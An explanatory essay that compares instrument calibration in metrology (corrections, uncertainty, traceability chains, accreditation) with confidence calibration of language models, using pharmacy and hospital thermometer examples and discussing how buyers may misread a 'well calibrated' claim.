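# Calibrating instruments and calibrating language models: reference standards, traceability and confidence

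## Two practices called calibration

Calibration means different things in metrology and machine learning. In metrology, the science of measurement, people calibrate an instrument by comparing its reading with a reference of known value and using the comparison to correct later readings. In machine learning, the field that builds computer systems by fitting them to data, researchers call a language model calibrated when the confidence attached to its answers matches how often those answers are right. Both meanings are well established in their own fields, and both become relevant when somebody who buys or depends on an AI system finds the word on a data sheet.

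Calling a thermometer calibrated means that somebody compared it, at some date, with a more trustworthy reference and recorded the difference, not that it is right a certain share of the time. Calling a language model calibrated means that its confidence matched its accuracy over a large batch of answers, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence were correct, about 60% of those given with 60% confidence, and so on. A model can be calibrated in this sense even if nobody has checked the answer now on the screen.

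### The thermometer

A measurement gives a number to a property of something, such as its temperature, weight or length. According to Bell's *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement* (1999), measuring always takes an instrument of some kind, such as a ruler, stopwatch, weighing scale or thermometer. An instrument's indication is the value it displays before any correction. The indication may be in a different unit from the property being measured. A resistance thermometer, one of Bell's examples, gives an output in ohms, and calibration supplies the relation that converts ohms to degrees.

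Suppose a pharmacy keeps a digital thermometer in a fridge whose contents must stay below 8 °C, and one morning the display shows 8.1 °C. That reading alone doesn't establish that the fridge is too warm, because thermometers drift with age and this one may be slightly off. Suppose also that a laboratory had earlier put the thermometer in a water bath next to a reference thermometer, and that it showed 8.3 °C when the reference showed 8.00 °C. The pharmacy's thermometer therefore reads 0.3 °C too high, at least near that temperature. The pharmacist subtracts 0.3 from 8.1, gets 7.8 °C, and leaves the stock where it is.

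The thermometer still reads 0.3 degrees too high, since nobody repaired or reset it, but the pharmacist now knows the error. A calibrated thermometer can therefore read wrong, provided that somebody has worked out by how much. Bell describes calibration as a comparison against a reference to find any errors in the values an instrument indicates, with the correction as a separate number that the user adds afterwards. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, includes both steps in its formal definition, first establishing how indications relate to the values that standards supply and then using that relation to get a result from an indication.

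The reference thermometer in the bath served as a measurement standard, meaning an object, system or material that embodies a known value with a stated uncertainty. JCGM's *measurement standard*, the vocabulary's entry for the term, gives as examples a one-kilogram mass with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms, a 100-ohm resistor with an uncertainty of a millionth of an ohm, and a solution with a pH of 7.072 and an uncertainty of 0.006. According to the same entry, English also uses "standard" for a written specification, while French has separate words, *étalon* for the reference object and *norme* for the document. The difference matters for AI because a product may comply with a written standard without anyone having compared it with a measurement standard.

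Uncertainty is the doubt that remains about any measurement. Bell explains that expressing it takes two numbers, the width of a margin and how sure one is that the true value lies inside it. Her example is a stick that measures 20 centimetres, plus or minus 1 centimetre, at a confidence level of 95%. She distinguishes uncertainty from error, which is the difference between the measured value and the true one. An error can be corrected if its size is known; otherwise it contributes to the uncertainty.

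In the fridge example, the 0.3 was an error, and the correction removed it. Some uncertainty remains because the reference thermometer is itself slightly uncertain, the display shows only one decimal, and the bath's temperature was not perfectly even. If these add up to 0.1 degrees either way at 95% confidence, the fridge is between 7.7 and 7.9 degrees, which is below the limit. Had the display shown 8.3, the corrected result would have been 8.0 and the uncertainty range would have straddled the limit. By Bell's rule, the pharmacist could not then have drawn a firm conclusion.

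The laboratory checks its reference by comparing it with a better one, which has itself been compared with a better one still. A result has metrological traceability when it rests on a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons. According to a note in JCGM's *metrological traceability*, traceability does not guarantee that there are no mistakes or that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose at hand.

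### The language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), represents it as a function from the space of text sequences to itself, and lists summarising, translating and conversation among its common uses. Developers train such a model largely by having it predict how passages of text continue. Below, an answer means whatever text the model produces in reply to a question.

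Suppose the same pharmacy also has a language model on the counter computer, set up to end each answer with a percentage. A staff member asks how long a certain bottle of eye drops keeps once opened. The reply is four weeks, confidence 90%. Confidence here means the stated probability that the answer is correct.

There are two main ways to get such a number. A developer with access to the model's internals can compute one from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words as it writes. Anyone else can ask the model to state one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well stated confidence matches accuracy, gets the number by prompting, so it can include commercial systems whose internals are closed. A number obtained this way is generated text, like the answer before it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*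 (2026) objects that a model learns in training how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it. This objection helps the paper's case for a rival kind of model, which is a reason for caution, but its account of where the number comes from seems fair. The number may still be useful, because learned phrasing might track the truth quite well. The only way to find out is to count how often the model's answers are right at each level of stated confidence.

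A tester can check a model's calibration by asking it a thousand questions, recording each answer with its stated confidence, marking which answers are correct, and grouping them by confidence. If 200 answers came with 90% confidence and 180 of them were correct, the model is well calibrated at that level. If another 300 came with 70% confidence and only 150 were correct, the model is overconfident at that level, since it was right half the time. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for repairing such mismatches, explains calibration through the same kind of grouping and notes that a model can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another.

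Pooling answers is necessary here. If the advice on the eye drops turns out to be wrong, that does not show that 90% was the wrong number, because one in ten answers at that level should be wrong. If the advice turns out to be right, that does not show that 90% was the right number either. The match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers is called confidence calibration from here on. It is a property of a collection of answers, not of a single answer.

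Calibration is also different from accuracy. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, treats it as a separate assessment that complements accuracy. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that is always correct but always gives a probability of 0.6, which should get a poor calibration score because it is right far more than 60% of the time. A model that is correct 60% of the time and assigns 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the percentage doesn't help its user tell which answers to trust.

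All of this depends on grading, which means deciding which answers are correct. The grader may be a person, an ordinary program or another model. Grading the answer about the eye drops looks easy, because the grader can check it against the period given in the manufacturer's leaflet. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, usually comes with an answer key that serves the same purpose. But people also ask language models for open-ended answers, meaning free text for which nobody has fixed a single correct version in advance. An example is a page of advice for a patient who is about to fly abroad for two weeks with insulin. Two good replies might share almost no sentences, and a third might be accurate in every line but omit the one thing this patient needed to know. Before anyone can say that 80% of such answers were "correct", someone must decide what counts as correct.

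Both fields state confidence as a percentage, but the percentage applies to different things. In Bell's example, the 95% applies to a margin around the stick's measured length, and widening that margin to two centimetres either way raises the confidence. A language model's 90% applies to an answer, such as "four weeks", that is either right or wrong. The answer has no margin, so a confidence of 99% would not turn it into a range.

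### What a buyer hears

Suppose the pharmacist is choosing between two models, and the brochure for one describes it as "well calibrated". She knows the phrase from her fridge. To her it means that somebody compared the device with an authoritative reference and recorded the comparison, and that its readings are right to within a small, known margin. So she infers that the model's answers have been checked against a standard, individually or at least as a class, and she lets the staff act on them without opening the leaflet.

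People reasonably make inferences like hers every day. Morley and Trumpfheller (2024) observe in *Metrology in Short* that people who buy a litre of water in Berlin assume it is the same litre they would get in Rome, without wondering who checks. Somebody does check litres, but the brochure claims only that the model's percentages matched its rate of correct answers on some set of test questions. That could be true even if nobody had ever looked at its answers about eye drops. If the pharmacy's questions resemble the test questions and fifty answers a week come with 90%, she should expect about five wrong ones a week even from a perfectly calibrated model, and she can't tell from the percentages which five.

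Calibrating the fridge thermometer changed the figure she cared about, from 8.1 to 7.8. A developer who finds a model overconfident can also fit a correction, called recalibration, but this changes only the percentage attached to the answer. The model may now give 75% instead of 90% for the eye drops, but its answer is still four weeks, even if that is wrong. The lower percentage may prompt somebody to look up the right period in the leaflet, which is a real benefit.

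The confusion can also run the other way. The pharmacist might reject a "poorly calibrated" model as unreliable, when it could be one that is always correct but always reports 60% confidence. A machine-learning engineer who hears that the fridge thermometer is calibrated might assume its display is exact, and so be 0.3 degrees out. Even within machine learning, there is no single agreed measure of "well calibrated". Lane counts 82 major metrics for the gap between confidence and accuracy in classifiers and object detectors, so a buyer reading the brochure has to ask which measure the vendor used, and on what questions.

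### Three questions

Calibrating a thermometer establishes, roughly, the size of its error at certain temperatures, with a stated uncertainty. How far that result applies, and how long it stays valid once the thermometer is back in the fridge, depends on how the laboratory did the work. Calibrating a language model establishes, roughly, that its confidence agrees with its accuracy over one batch of questions. It is unclear how much we can infer from that agreement about the next question.

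The two practices are arguably one operation. In both, someone compares an output with something taken to be right, and the comparison can yield a rule for adjusting later outputs. But the parts are hard to match up. If the model is the instrument, its indication might be the answer or the percentage. The answer, "four weeks", can be compared with the leaflet, but confidence calibration corrects the percentage, not the answer. No leaflet contains the true probability that the answer is right; there is only a count of how many answers were right over a large set. Grading also gives a verdict of yes or no, and Bell remarks that a procedure with that kind of outcome is often a test and not a measurement. Metrologists are still revising their vocabulary too. The definitions above follow its third edition. The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which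 went out to a vote between April and July 2026, adds a chapter on properties that come in classes without order or size, such as blood groups. "Correct" and "incorrect" may be classes of that sort.

An open-ended answer may have no reference to check it against, and nobody who could certify one. The fridge thermometer is checked against a better thermometer, and that one against a better one still, with a record at every step. "Four weeks" can be checked against a leaflet, a fixed text that two people can read and agree on. It is not obvious what the page of advice about flying with insulin should be checked against. The reference could be a model answer written by a specialist, a list of points that any good reply must cover, the verdict of a panel, or the verdict of another language model. Each of these would need some account of its own uncertainty, and somebody with the standing to vouch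 for it, before it could serve as a reference.

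## How an instrument is calibrated

The pharmacist could subtract a constant 0.3 °C from her fridge reading because she only cared about temperatures near 8 °C, where a laboratory had compared her thermometer with a reference. Many users need a wider range, and an instrument's error tends to change along its scale, so a laboratory compares the instrument with standards at several values and works out a rule for the values in between.

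The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition of the JCGM vocabulary, defines calibration in entry 2.39 as a two-step operation under specified conditions. The first step relates the standards' values to the instrument's indications, with uncertainties on both. The second uses this information to establish how to obtain a measurement result from an indication. A result generally means a value plus its uncertainty, so a corrected number alone is enough only when the uncertainty is too small to matter.

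According to a note under the entry, people often mistake the first step for the whole of calibration. Everyday descriptions also focus on it. Levene's *Calibration in machine learning* describes calibration in metrology as such a comparison, often with repeated readings to allow for random effects. But the laboratory learns from the comparison only what the thermometer shows when the temperature is 37 degrees. A nurse needs to work out the temperature from what the thermometer shows.

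### A thermometer in two baths

The first step in calibrating a hospital's digital patient thermometer is to compare it with a reference thermometer. A technician lowers the probe into a stirred water bath, where the reference thermometer gives the temperature as 37.00 °C, and waits for the display to settle. It shows 36.80 °C. In a second bath, at 40.00 °C, it shows 39.90 °C. The patient thermometer therefore reads 0.20 °C too low at the first temperature and 0.10 °C too low at the second.

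For the second step the laboratory needs a rule for indications between 36.80 and 39.90. The simplest is a straight line through the two points. If x is the indication and T the temperature, the line is

T = 37.00 + (x − 36.80) × 3.00 / 3.10

because the display moves by 3.10 while the water warms by 3.00. A nurse later takes a patient's temperature and reads 38.35. That is 1.55 above the lower indication, which is half of 3.10, so the temperature is halfway between the two baths, at 38.50 °C. The correction is 0.15, midway between 0.20 and 0.10.

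A graph of this line is a calibration curve. A laboratory may instead provide a formula, a table or a simple correction to add. Any of these will do if the user can convert the displayed value to a result and knows its uncertainty. The formula also gives answers for indications far outside the range of the baths, but those answers are unreliable. For an indication of 8.10 it returns 9.23 °C, a correction of more than a degree at a temperature where nobody has compared this thermometer with a reference.

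### Adjustment and verification

If the hospital wants the thermometer itself to show the correct temperature, a technician can often change a setting to achieve this. This is called adjustment. It changes the instrument, whereas calibration describes how the instrument behaves without changing it. The two are easy to confuse because many devices have a "calibrate" button that actually adjusts them, and OIML warns that people often mistakenly call adjustment "self-calibration". After an adjustment, the old calibration curve no longer applies, so the laboratory has to compare the thermometer with the baths again.

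Verification means providing objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, so its outcome is a pass or a fail. If the hospital requires every thermometer to be accurate to within 0.15 degrees between 37 and 40, this one fails at the lower bath. Its calibration was still successful, and a nurse can get good results from it by correcting its readings with the curve. Another thermometer might pass and come back with a sticker but no corrections, so its user would know that the error is at most 0.15 degrees but not its size or direction.

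How useful a pass is also depends on whether the requirements are adequate for the intended use. The vocabulary uses the word "validation" only when they are. Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which may also be validated for human serum. A thermometer that meets a requirement written for bath water may still not meet one suitable for fevers.

### What the certificate covers

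The laboratory issues a certificate that typically lists the thermometer's serial number, the date, the bath temperatures, the indications, the corrections and their uncertainties. It should also give the conditions, such as how deep the probe was in the water. In *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) describe the calibration reports of NIST, the United States' national metrology institute, as records of the result of a calibration. The result applies only to one thermometer on one day. Another thermometer of the same make needs its own test in the baths to get a calibration curve. Accreditation, a formal recognition that a laboratory is competent, gives a reader more reason to believe the figures but doesn't extend them to other thermometers or later dates.

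Instruments drift, and Beamex's *What is calibration* lists this loss of accuracy over time among the main reasons to recalibrate. Beamex sells calibration equipment and so has an interest in frequent calibration, but drift is common enough that OIML's vocabulary lists information about it among the usual inputs to an uncertainty estimate. Beamex gives no universal interval between calibrations. The choice depends, among other things, on how stable the instrument has been, how important its readings are, what the manufacturer recommends and what the consequences of a failure would be.

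The owner learns how stable an instrument is by comparing successive certificates. Suppose last year's certificate for the hospital thermometer gave indications of 36.86 and 39.96 in the same two baths, and both have since fallen by 0.06. A nurse still using last year's curve would correct a reading of 38.35 to 38.44 instead of 38.50. That error is small, so the hospital may decide that yearly calibration is enough. If the indications had fallen by half a degree, every reading since the last calibration would be in doubt, because nobody could say when the change happened. A careful technician therefore records what the thermometer shows on arrival before adjusting anything, since adjusting it first would destroy the evidence of how it had changed over the past year.

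### Comparing numbers or modelling a process

The calculation above treats the thermometer as a closed box that takes in a temperature and gives out a number, and calibration as pairing the inputs with the outputs. Philosophers call this a black-box view. It works well enough for that calculation, but Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement at McGill University, thinks it leaves out most of what makes a calibration succeed.

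Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, describes calibration as a modelling activity in which people build theoretical and statistical models of the measurement process and test predictions derived from them. On this account, the measurement outcome is the range of values that best satisfies criteria such as the models' predictive accuracy and their agreement with each other. Tal strictly distinguishes these outcomes from the instrument's indications.

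Practising metrologists do write calibration down this way. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, starts from a balance whose indication x equals the mass on the pan M, plus a fixed offset O, plus a random error E that differs at each weighing:

x = M + O + E

Calibration turns this equation, which describes the balance, into a way of measuring mass. In the first step, the laboratory puts a standard on the pan and estimates O. If a 100.00-gram standard shows as 100.03, the offset is about 0.03 grams. In the second step, the laboratory solves the equation for M, so an object that shows as 250.08 weighs about 250.05 grams. The remaining error comes from the error in the value assigned to the standard, the random error in weighing the standard, and the random error in weighing the object.

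That model gives the wrong answer for the thermometer. A laboratory that assumed a fixed offset and used only the 37-degree bath would add 0.20 to every reading and turn 38.35 into 38.55. With only the 40-degree bath, it would add 0.10 and get 38.45. With both baths and a straight line, the result is 38.50. The thermometer displays 38.35 in all three cases, but the results differ because the laboratory makes different assumptions about how the error behaves.

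The straight line is an assumption too. Two baths can't test it, since a straight line passes through any two points. But it predicts that in a third bath at 38.50 °C the thermometer will show 38.35. If the technician sees 38.35, or a value within the scatter of repeated readings, the model has passed a test it could have failed. If the display shows 38.20, the laboratory needs to fit a curve or explain the discrepancy. Tal has this kind of model construction and testing in mind, and treating calibration as a list of matched pairs leaves out most of this work.

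The history of thermometry gives a reason not to take the line for granted. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) recounts a puzzle raised by the physicist Ernst Mach. Fluids don't expand in proportion to one another when heated, so two thermometers with different fluids could agree at 37 and at 40 but disagree in between. Mach held that there was no fact about which fluid expanded more uniformly until people chose one as the standard. Tal sides with later historical work, which finds that the choice rested more on evidence and less on convention than Mach thought. Nineteenth-century scientists settled on air based on detailed experiments comparing how reproducible the results were from thermometers with different fluids.

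A model also matters when the instrument is used outside the bath. Many electronic thermometers pass a small current through a sensor and measure its resistance, and the current warms the sensor slightly. Stirred water carries that heat away better than still air does. Suppose a nurse hangs the hospital thermometer in the air of an incubator, where it shows 36.80. The curve from the baths gives 37.00, but if the sensor runs 0.08 degrees warmer in still air than in the water, the better answer is 36.92. A black-box account cannot include this correction, because its list of matched pairs contains no information about current or air. A white-box model can, since it treats the measurement as a set of connected parts (here the sensor, the circuit, the display and the surroundings), each with its own behaviour.

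Tal writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* that the same indications can support different outcomes depending on how people model the measurement process. In his 2012 dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement*, he goes further, arguing that claims about accuracy and error can only be settled relative to a choice of idealised modelling assumptions. The incubator example makes this plausible, because whether 37.00 was an error depends on whether the sensor was warming itself, which the display doesn't show. Giordani and Mari (2012) report in *Measurement, Models, Uncertainty* that researchers increasingly accept this role for models, whereas an older tradition held that measurement delivered pure data about the physical world.

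Tal's most contentious claim is that calibration doesn't strictly need measurement standards, although they help to keep large networks of measurements consistent. This conflicts with the vocabulary's definition, whose first step mentions standards. Another entry in the vocabulary does allow something close to it, a procedure that obtains a value without any standard for the same kind of quantity, such as finding the volume of water from a 50-millilitre pipette by weighing the water and using its density. But the balance was presumably calibrated with standard masses, so the example shows only that one can do without a particular standard, which is less than Tal claims.

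Tal holds that calibration establishes accuracy by checking that models cohere, and that correlations between instruments' readings cannot do this on their own. Venner (2022), in *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, a reader's commentary on a related chapter by Tal, doubts that coherence is a complete description. He also objects that an example with metal blocks of "known lengths" does not explain how anyone makes a block of known length. The objection has some force, because the 37.00 in the first bath also has to be established somehow. Coherence can also be easy to achieve without accuracy. For example, two thermometers hanging beside the same heater will agree with each other but both give the wrong temperature for the bath.

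Tal's requirement is stricter. Outcomes must stay consistent across different instruments, environments and models, so moving the probes away from the heater would expose the mistake. The encyclopedia gives the example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, which seems circular because the thermometer itself relies on the expansion of mercury. Calibrating it against a gas thermometer whose working doesn't presuppose that law avoids the circularity. Agreement between the two is good evidence because they could easily have disagreed.

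For a hospital thermometer in its usual range, the black-box view and Tal's give the same value, 38.50. The black-box view is a reasonable shortcut when somebody has already checked that the error changes smoothly and that conditions in use resemble those in the bath. Tal's account better explains why the shortcut works and shows where to look when the shortcut fails.

### The next reading

The next time the display shows 38.35, the nurse can take the probe's temperature to be 38.50 °C, within some margin. This margin is wider than the one on the certificate because it also has to cover the scatter of single readings and possible drift since the calibration. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.02 degrees for the certificate's correction, 0.03 for the scatter and 0.06 for the drift, the last based on last year's change. If the three are independent, their squares can be added, giving 0.0049,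 and the square root of that is 0.07. Doubling it gives a margin of 0.14 at roughly 95% confidence, so the probe is probably between 38.36 and 38.64 °C.

Taking ten readings in a row instead of one shrinks the margin only from 0.14 to about 0.13. Averaging removes most of the scatter but not the drift or the error in the correction, which push every reading the same way. However, *Modelling Metrological Traceability* shows that when somebody weighs two objects on the same balance, the calibration errors cancel in the difference, at least in the simple model with a fixed offset. Similarly, if the patient's reading falls from 38.35 in the morning to 37.42 in the evening, the corrected fall is 0.90 degrees, and most of the drift cancels. The margin on the fall is then about 0.08, narrower than the margin on either temperature.

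These figures apply to the probe. If it was in the patient's armpit, the thermometer gives the temperature of the armpit, and calibration in a water bath doesn't show how that relates to the temperature deeper in the patient's body. The margin also assumes that the thermometer still behaves as it did in the laboratory, apart from ordinary drift. If somebody dropped it yesterday, the certificate would be unchanged and the calculation would still give 0.14. Laboratories guard against this by checking their instruments between calibrations. Possolo and colleagues describe programmes at NIST that typically monitor the stability of instruments before and after staff use them for a measurement. A hospital can similarly check the thermometer in a 37-degree bath every month. If it shows 36.80 at the checks before and after a patient's reading, the nurse has good reason to trust the correction she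 applied in between.

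## Traceability: the documented chain to a reference

The correction that turned the nurse's 38.35 into 38.50 °C depends on the laboratory's reference thermometer, which read 37.00 and 40.00 °C in the baths. If the reference was reading 0.3 degrees too high that day, her corrected result is also 0.3 degrees too high, as is every result from the other thermometers the laboratory calibrated against it. Nothing on the ward would reveal this error. The documented chain of comparisons linking the reference thermometer to higher-level standards protects against it.

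That chain makes the nurse's result metrologically traceable. JCGM prefers the full term "metrological traceability" wherever confusion is possible, because "traceability" alone can also mean the history of an item, such as a blood sample's route from the patient to the laboratory.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Entry 2.41 of the vocabulary defines traceability as a "property of a measurement result". A result such as 38.50 ± 0.11 °C can therefore be traceable, but a thermometer, a laboratory or a company cannot. According to Possolo and colleagues, the phrase "traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for a connection through NIST to the International System of Units (SI) or to some other specified reference. Catalogues offer "traceable thermometers", but the buyer of one gets an instrument with a calibration certificate, which can serve as one link in the chain if the buyer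 supplies the others.

Traceability requires that the result "can be related to a reference". JCGM accepts as references a standard, a measurement procedure, or a realisation of a unit's definition, meaning an apparatus built to produce the quantity the definition describes. The record has to include when the reference was used, since references change over time. A calibration can need more than one reference. *Metrological Traceability: Its Meaning for Industry and Society* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that calibrating a weighing scale also involves measuring air pressure, temperature, humidity and sometimes local gravity, each with its own reference. In such cases JCGM allows the chain to branch, and asks for effort on each branch in proportion to its effect on the result. As a practical test, Possolo and colleagues ask whether a change in the input, or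 in its uncertainty, would alter the reported digits.

*Modelling Metrological Traceability* remarks that "documented" is an odd word to find in a scientific definition. The definition includes it because people outside the laboratory have to be able to audit the chain. If a fire destroyed the laboratory's records, the hospital's thermometer would still give the same readings, but nobody could any longer show that its results were traceable.

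The comparisons in an "unbroken chain of calibrations" are made on different dates, and the instruments age in between, though the phrase suggests that all the links hold at the same moment. The 2025 preprint instead compares the process to a relay race in which the baton picks up sweat and dents on every lap. Whoever holds the instrument has to estimate how it has changed since its last calibration, then adjust the value, widen the uncertainty, or both. Staff at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the intergovernmental body near Paris that coordinates the world's measurement system, did this for decades with their platinum-iridium kilograms. The nurse's margin included a small allowance for drift for the same reason.

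Finally, the definition describes the calibrations in the chain as "each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". The vocabulary has defined traceability since its first edition in 1984, but the definition did not mention uncertainty until the second, in 1993. According to the preprint, this wording leads people to think that only calibrations contribute, when the final measurement also adds uncertainty, often more than all the calibrations together. The preprint finds the same misreading in ISO 9001, a quality management standard under which more than 800,000 organisations hold certificates. It says that ISO 9001 requires calibrated equipment but does not mention the measuring process, the competence of the person measuring, or how to choose the interval between calibrations. A factory could meet the requirement and still produce results that are not traceable. Possolo and colleagues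 likewise hold that sending an instrument for calibration, even to NIST, is not enough for traceability.

Traceability guarantees neither a small uncertainty nor the absence of mistakes, according to JCGM's fifth note. A result of 38 ± 3 °C can be traceable but useless for deciding whether a patient has a fever, and a nurse can enter a traceable reading of 38.50 °C on the wrong patient's chart. A cheap thermometer with no papers may happen to be right. Traceability gives people outside the ward a reason to believe a reading to within its stated uncertainty.

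### From the kelvin to the ward

For the nurse's thermometer, the chain starts at the kelvin, the SI unit of temperature, which is the same size as a degree Celsius. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by fixing the value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to the energy of moving particles. A thermometer can't be compared directly with a definition, so national institutes use an agreed set of fixed points, the temperatures at which pure substances change state. Ice, liquid water and water vapour coexist in a sealed cell at 0.01 °C, and indium freezes at 156.5985 °C. Between those two points, institutes measure temperatures with a platinum thermometer and an agreed formula. This practical scale dates from 1990 and, near body temperature, differs from the temperature as defined by a few thousandths of a degree, too little to matter in a hospital.

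The institute calibrates a reference thermometer for an accredited laboratory. The laboratory uses it to calibrate the hospital's thermometer in the two baths, and the nurse uses that thermometer on a patient. Suppose the hospital has its thermometers calibrated more than once a year, which cuts the allowance for drift from 0.06 degrees to 0.04. Combined with the 0.03 for scatter, that gives an uncertainty of 0.05 degrees for the nurse's step. These figures and the others below are illustrative, and each is a standard uncertainty, meaning uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

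| Link | Main sources of doubt | Standard uncertainty (°C) | Combined so far (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute calibrates the laboratory's reference | Purity of the fixed points, the formula between them | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Laboratory stores and reads its reference | Ageing since the last calibration, the readout | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Laboratory compares the hospital's thermometer with the reference | Unevenness of the bath, rounding on the display | 0.02 | 0.022 |
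| Nurse takes a reading | Scatter, drift | 0.05 | 0.055 |

If the errors at the four links are independent, they combine by squares as before:

√(0.002² + 0.01² + 0.02² + 0.05²) = √0.003004 ≈ 0.055

Doubling this, which metrologists call applying a coverage factor of 2, gives the nurse's result as 38.50 ± 0.11 °C at roughly 95% confidence. The first three links combine to 0.022 °C, which appeared, rounded to 0.02, as "the certificate" in the earlier calculation. If the errors were not independent and all pushed the same way, the standard uncertainties would add up to 0.082 °C and the margin would be 0.16 °C.

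Most of the uncertainty arises on the ward, where the nurse's step accounts for over four fifths of the sum under the square root. Even if the national institute's standard had no uncertainty, the margin would still be 0.11. A hospital that wants more accurate readings should therefore buy a steadier thermometer before looking for a better calibration laboratory.

The upper links matter because everything below a link inherits its residual error. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* defines this error, which is what people trace along a chain, as the unknown remainder after every known correction. If the laboratory's reference reads 0.01 too high in spite of its certificate, every thermometer the laboratory calibrates will also read 0.01 too high. Comparing thermometers between two wards won't reveal the shared error, and averaging over fifty thermometers won't reduce it. The hospital could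 send half its thermometers to another laboratory and compare the two groups, but the two chains probably merge higher up, at the same national institute, and an error above that point would still go undetected.

A single missing figure breaks the chain. If the laboratory had no figure for the uncertainty from storing and reading its reference, the second row of the table would be empty and nobody could do the calculation. The 2025 preprint therefore treats traceability as all or nothing, so a result with three good links out of four is not traceable. Even if the missing figure is probably about 0.01, the nurse has only the laboratory's word for that, and the chain exists to replace such assurances with documented figures that can go into the calculation.

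### Who vouches for each link

Under NIST's policy, whoever provides a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and whoever uses the result must assess that claim. The laboratory is therefore responsible for its certificate, but the hospital is responsible for the temperature on the patient's chart. Among other things, Possolo and colleagues expect a provider to state which property it measured, describe the measuring system, give the value with its uncertainty, specify the reference at the time of the comparison, and have evidence that both instrument and reference were behaving normally then. The reference number of a NIST test report is not proof by itself, although people often quote one as if it were.

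Their checklist also covers transport to and from the laboratory, when the chain can easily break. Before shipping a thermometer, the hospital takes repeated readings by a fixed procedure and charts them. When the thermometer returns, staff repeat the procedure with the old corrections and compare the readings with the chart. If the readings have jumped, something happened in transit, and the new certificate may no longer describe how the thermometer behaves. Staff switch to the new corrections only after this check.

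NIST certifies traceability only for results that it provides itself, directly or through an official programme. It allows a manufacturer to state, if true, that NIST periodically calibrates the manufacturer's primary standards. The manufacturer may not use the calibration of one device to suggest that others of the same type perform as well, or that NIST recommends them.

A hospital can't inspect every laboratory it uses, so it relies on accreditation. An accreditation body checks a laboratory's facilities, equipment, staff and uncertainty analyses against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Possolo and colleagues stress that accreditation recognises a laboratory's competence but does not certify any individual result. NIST runs an accreditation programme in the United States but does not vouch for the traceability claims of the laboratories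 it accredits. Every calibration report must include the source of its traceability, and the user has to decide whether that source is good enough.

Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another. For a quarter of a century, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement under which laboratories' reports gained acceptance abroad. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from ILAC and its sister body for certification, according to its founding press release (2026). Peer evaluation continues, and certificates with the old marks remain valid during the transition. The new organisation covers 142 countries, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* by UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body.

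National institutes have no higher laboratory to calibrate their standards, so they compare standards with each other. In 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up a mutual recognition arrangement for this purpose. Regular comparisons show how closely the national standards agree, and a public database holds the results alongside each institute's stated capabilities. BIPM coordinates the system and runs some comparisons from its own laboratories. Its director told the CIPM in 2026 that a central location may become unnecessary for some quantities, for example where stable, portable artefacts become affordable.

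Although each institute accepts the other's certificates under this arrangement, a result traceable to the British institute's standards is not automatically traceable to NIST's. A regulator may decide from the comparison data that the two are equivalent for its purposes, but that is the regulator's own judgement.

### What justifies the top of the chain

The definitions of the units are conventions that governments agree on at a General Conference, so a definition of the kelvin, for example, cannot be inaccurate. Before the revision of the SI, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder. According to Possolo and colleagues, BIPM used that cylinder only about once in fifty years, which made it hard to keep its working standards tied to the unit. Laboratories can now realise the kilogram with a Kibble balance, which balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force.

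A particular apparatus may fail to realise the definition. For example, the water in a sealed cell may contain impurities that lower its triple point. To discover this, an institute has to know the cell's temperature, which the cell itself was supposed to provide.

In *Scientific Representation* (2008), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that people cannot settle what counts as measuring a quantity independently of settling what the quantity is. The mercury thermometer discussed earlier is an example of this problem, because it relies on the expansion it is meant to test. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, traces how thermometry escaped this circularity in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

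In Chang's account, people first accepted early devices, which had no numbers on them, because the liquid rose when things felt warmer to the hand. Later they trusted the device even when it disagreed with the hand. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a tepid bowl, the hands feel two different temperatures but the device shows only one. People trusted the device in such cases because it agreed with sensation most of the time.

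Thermometers also helped correct the fixed points used to calibrate them. Eighteenth-century makers marked their scales at the temperature of boiling water, and their thermometers then showed that this temperature varied, for instance with the vessel. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from an earlier one that nobody has fully justified, keeps most of it, and corrects some of it.

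A sceptic can reply that this explains how scientists came to agree but not whether they are right. Chang judges each stage of iteration by whether it serves aims such as precision and consistency better than the one before, and he does not claim that iteration must converge on the truth. Van Fraassen answers that it is a mistake to demand a first link justified without relying on existing instruments or theory, because the question only comes up for people who already have some of both.

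The independence of the methods seems to answer the sceptic better than either of these. Before the kelvin's redefinition, laboratories measured the Boltzmann constant from the speed of sound in a gas, from a gas's electrical properties, and from the electrical noise in a resistor. The methods rely on different physics, yet their values agreed to within a few parts in a million. A common error would have had to affect all three by almost the same amount, which is possible but hard to believe.

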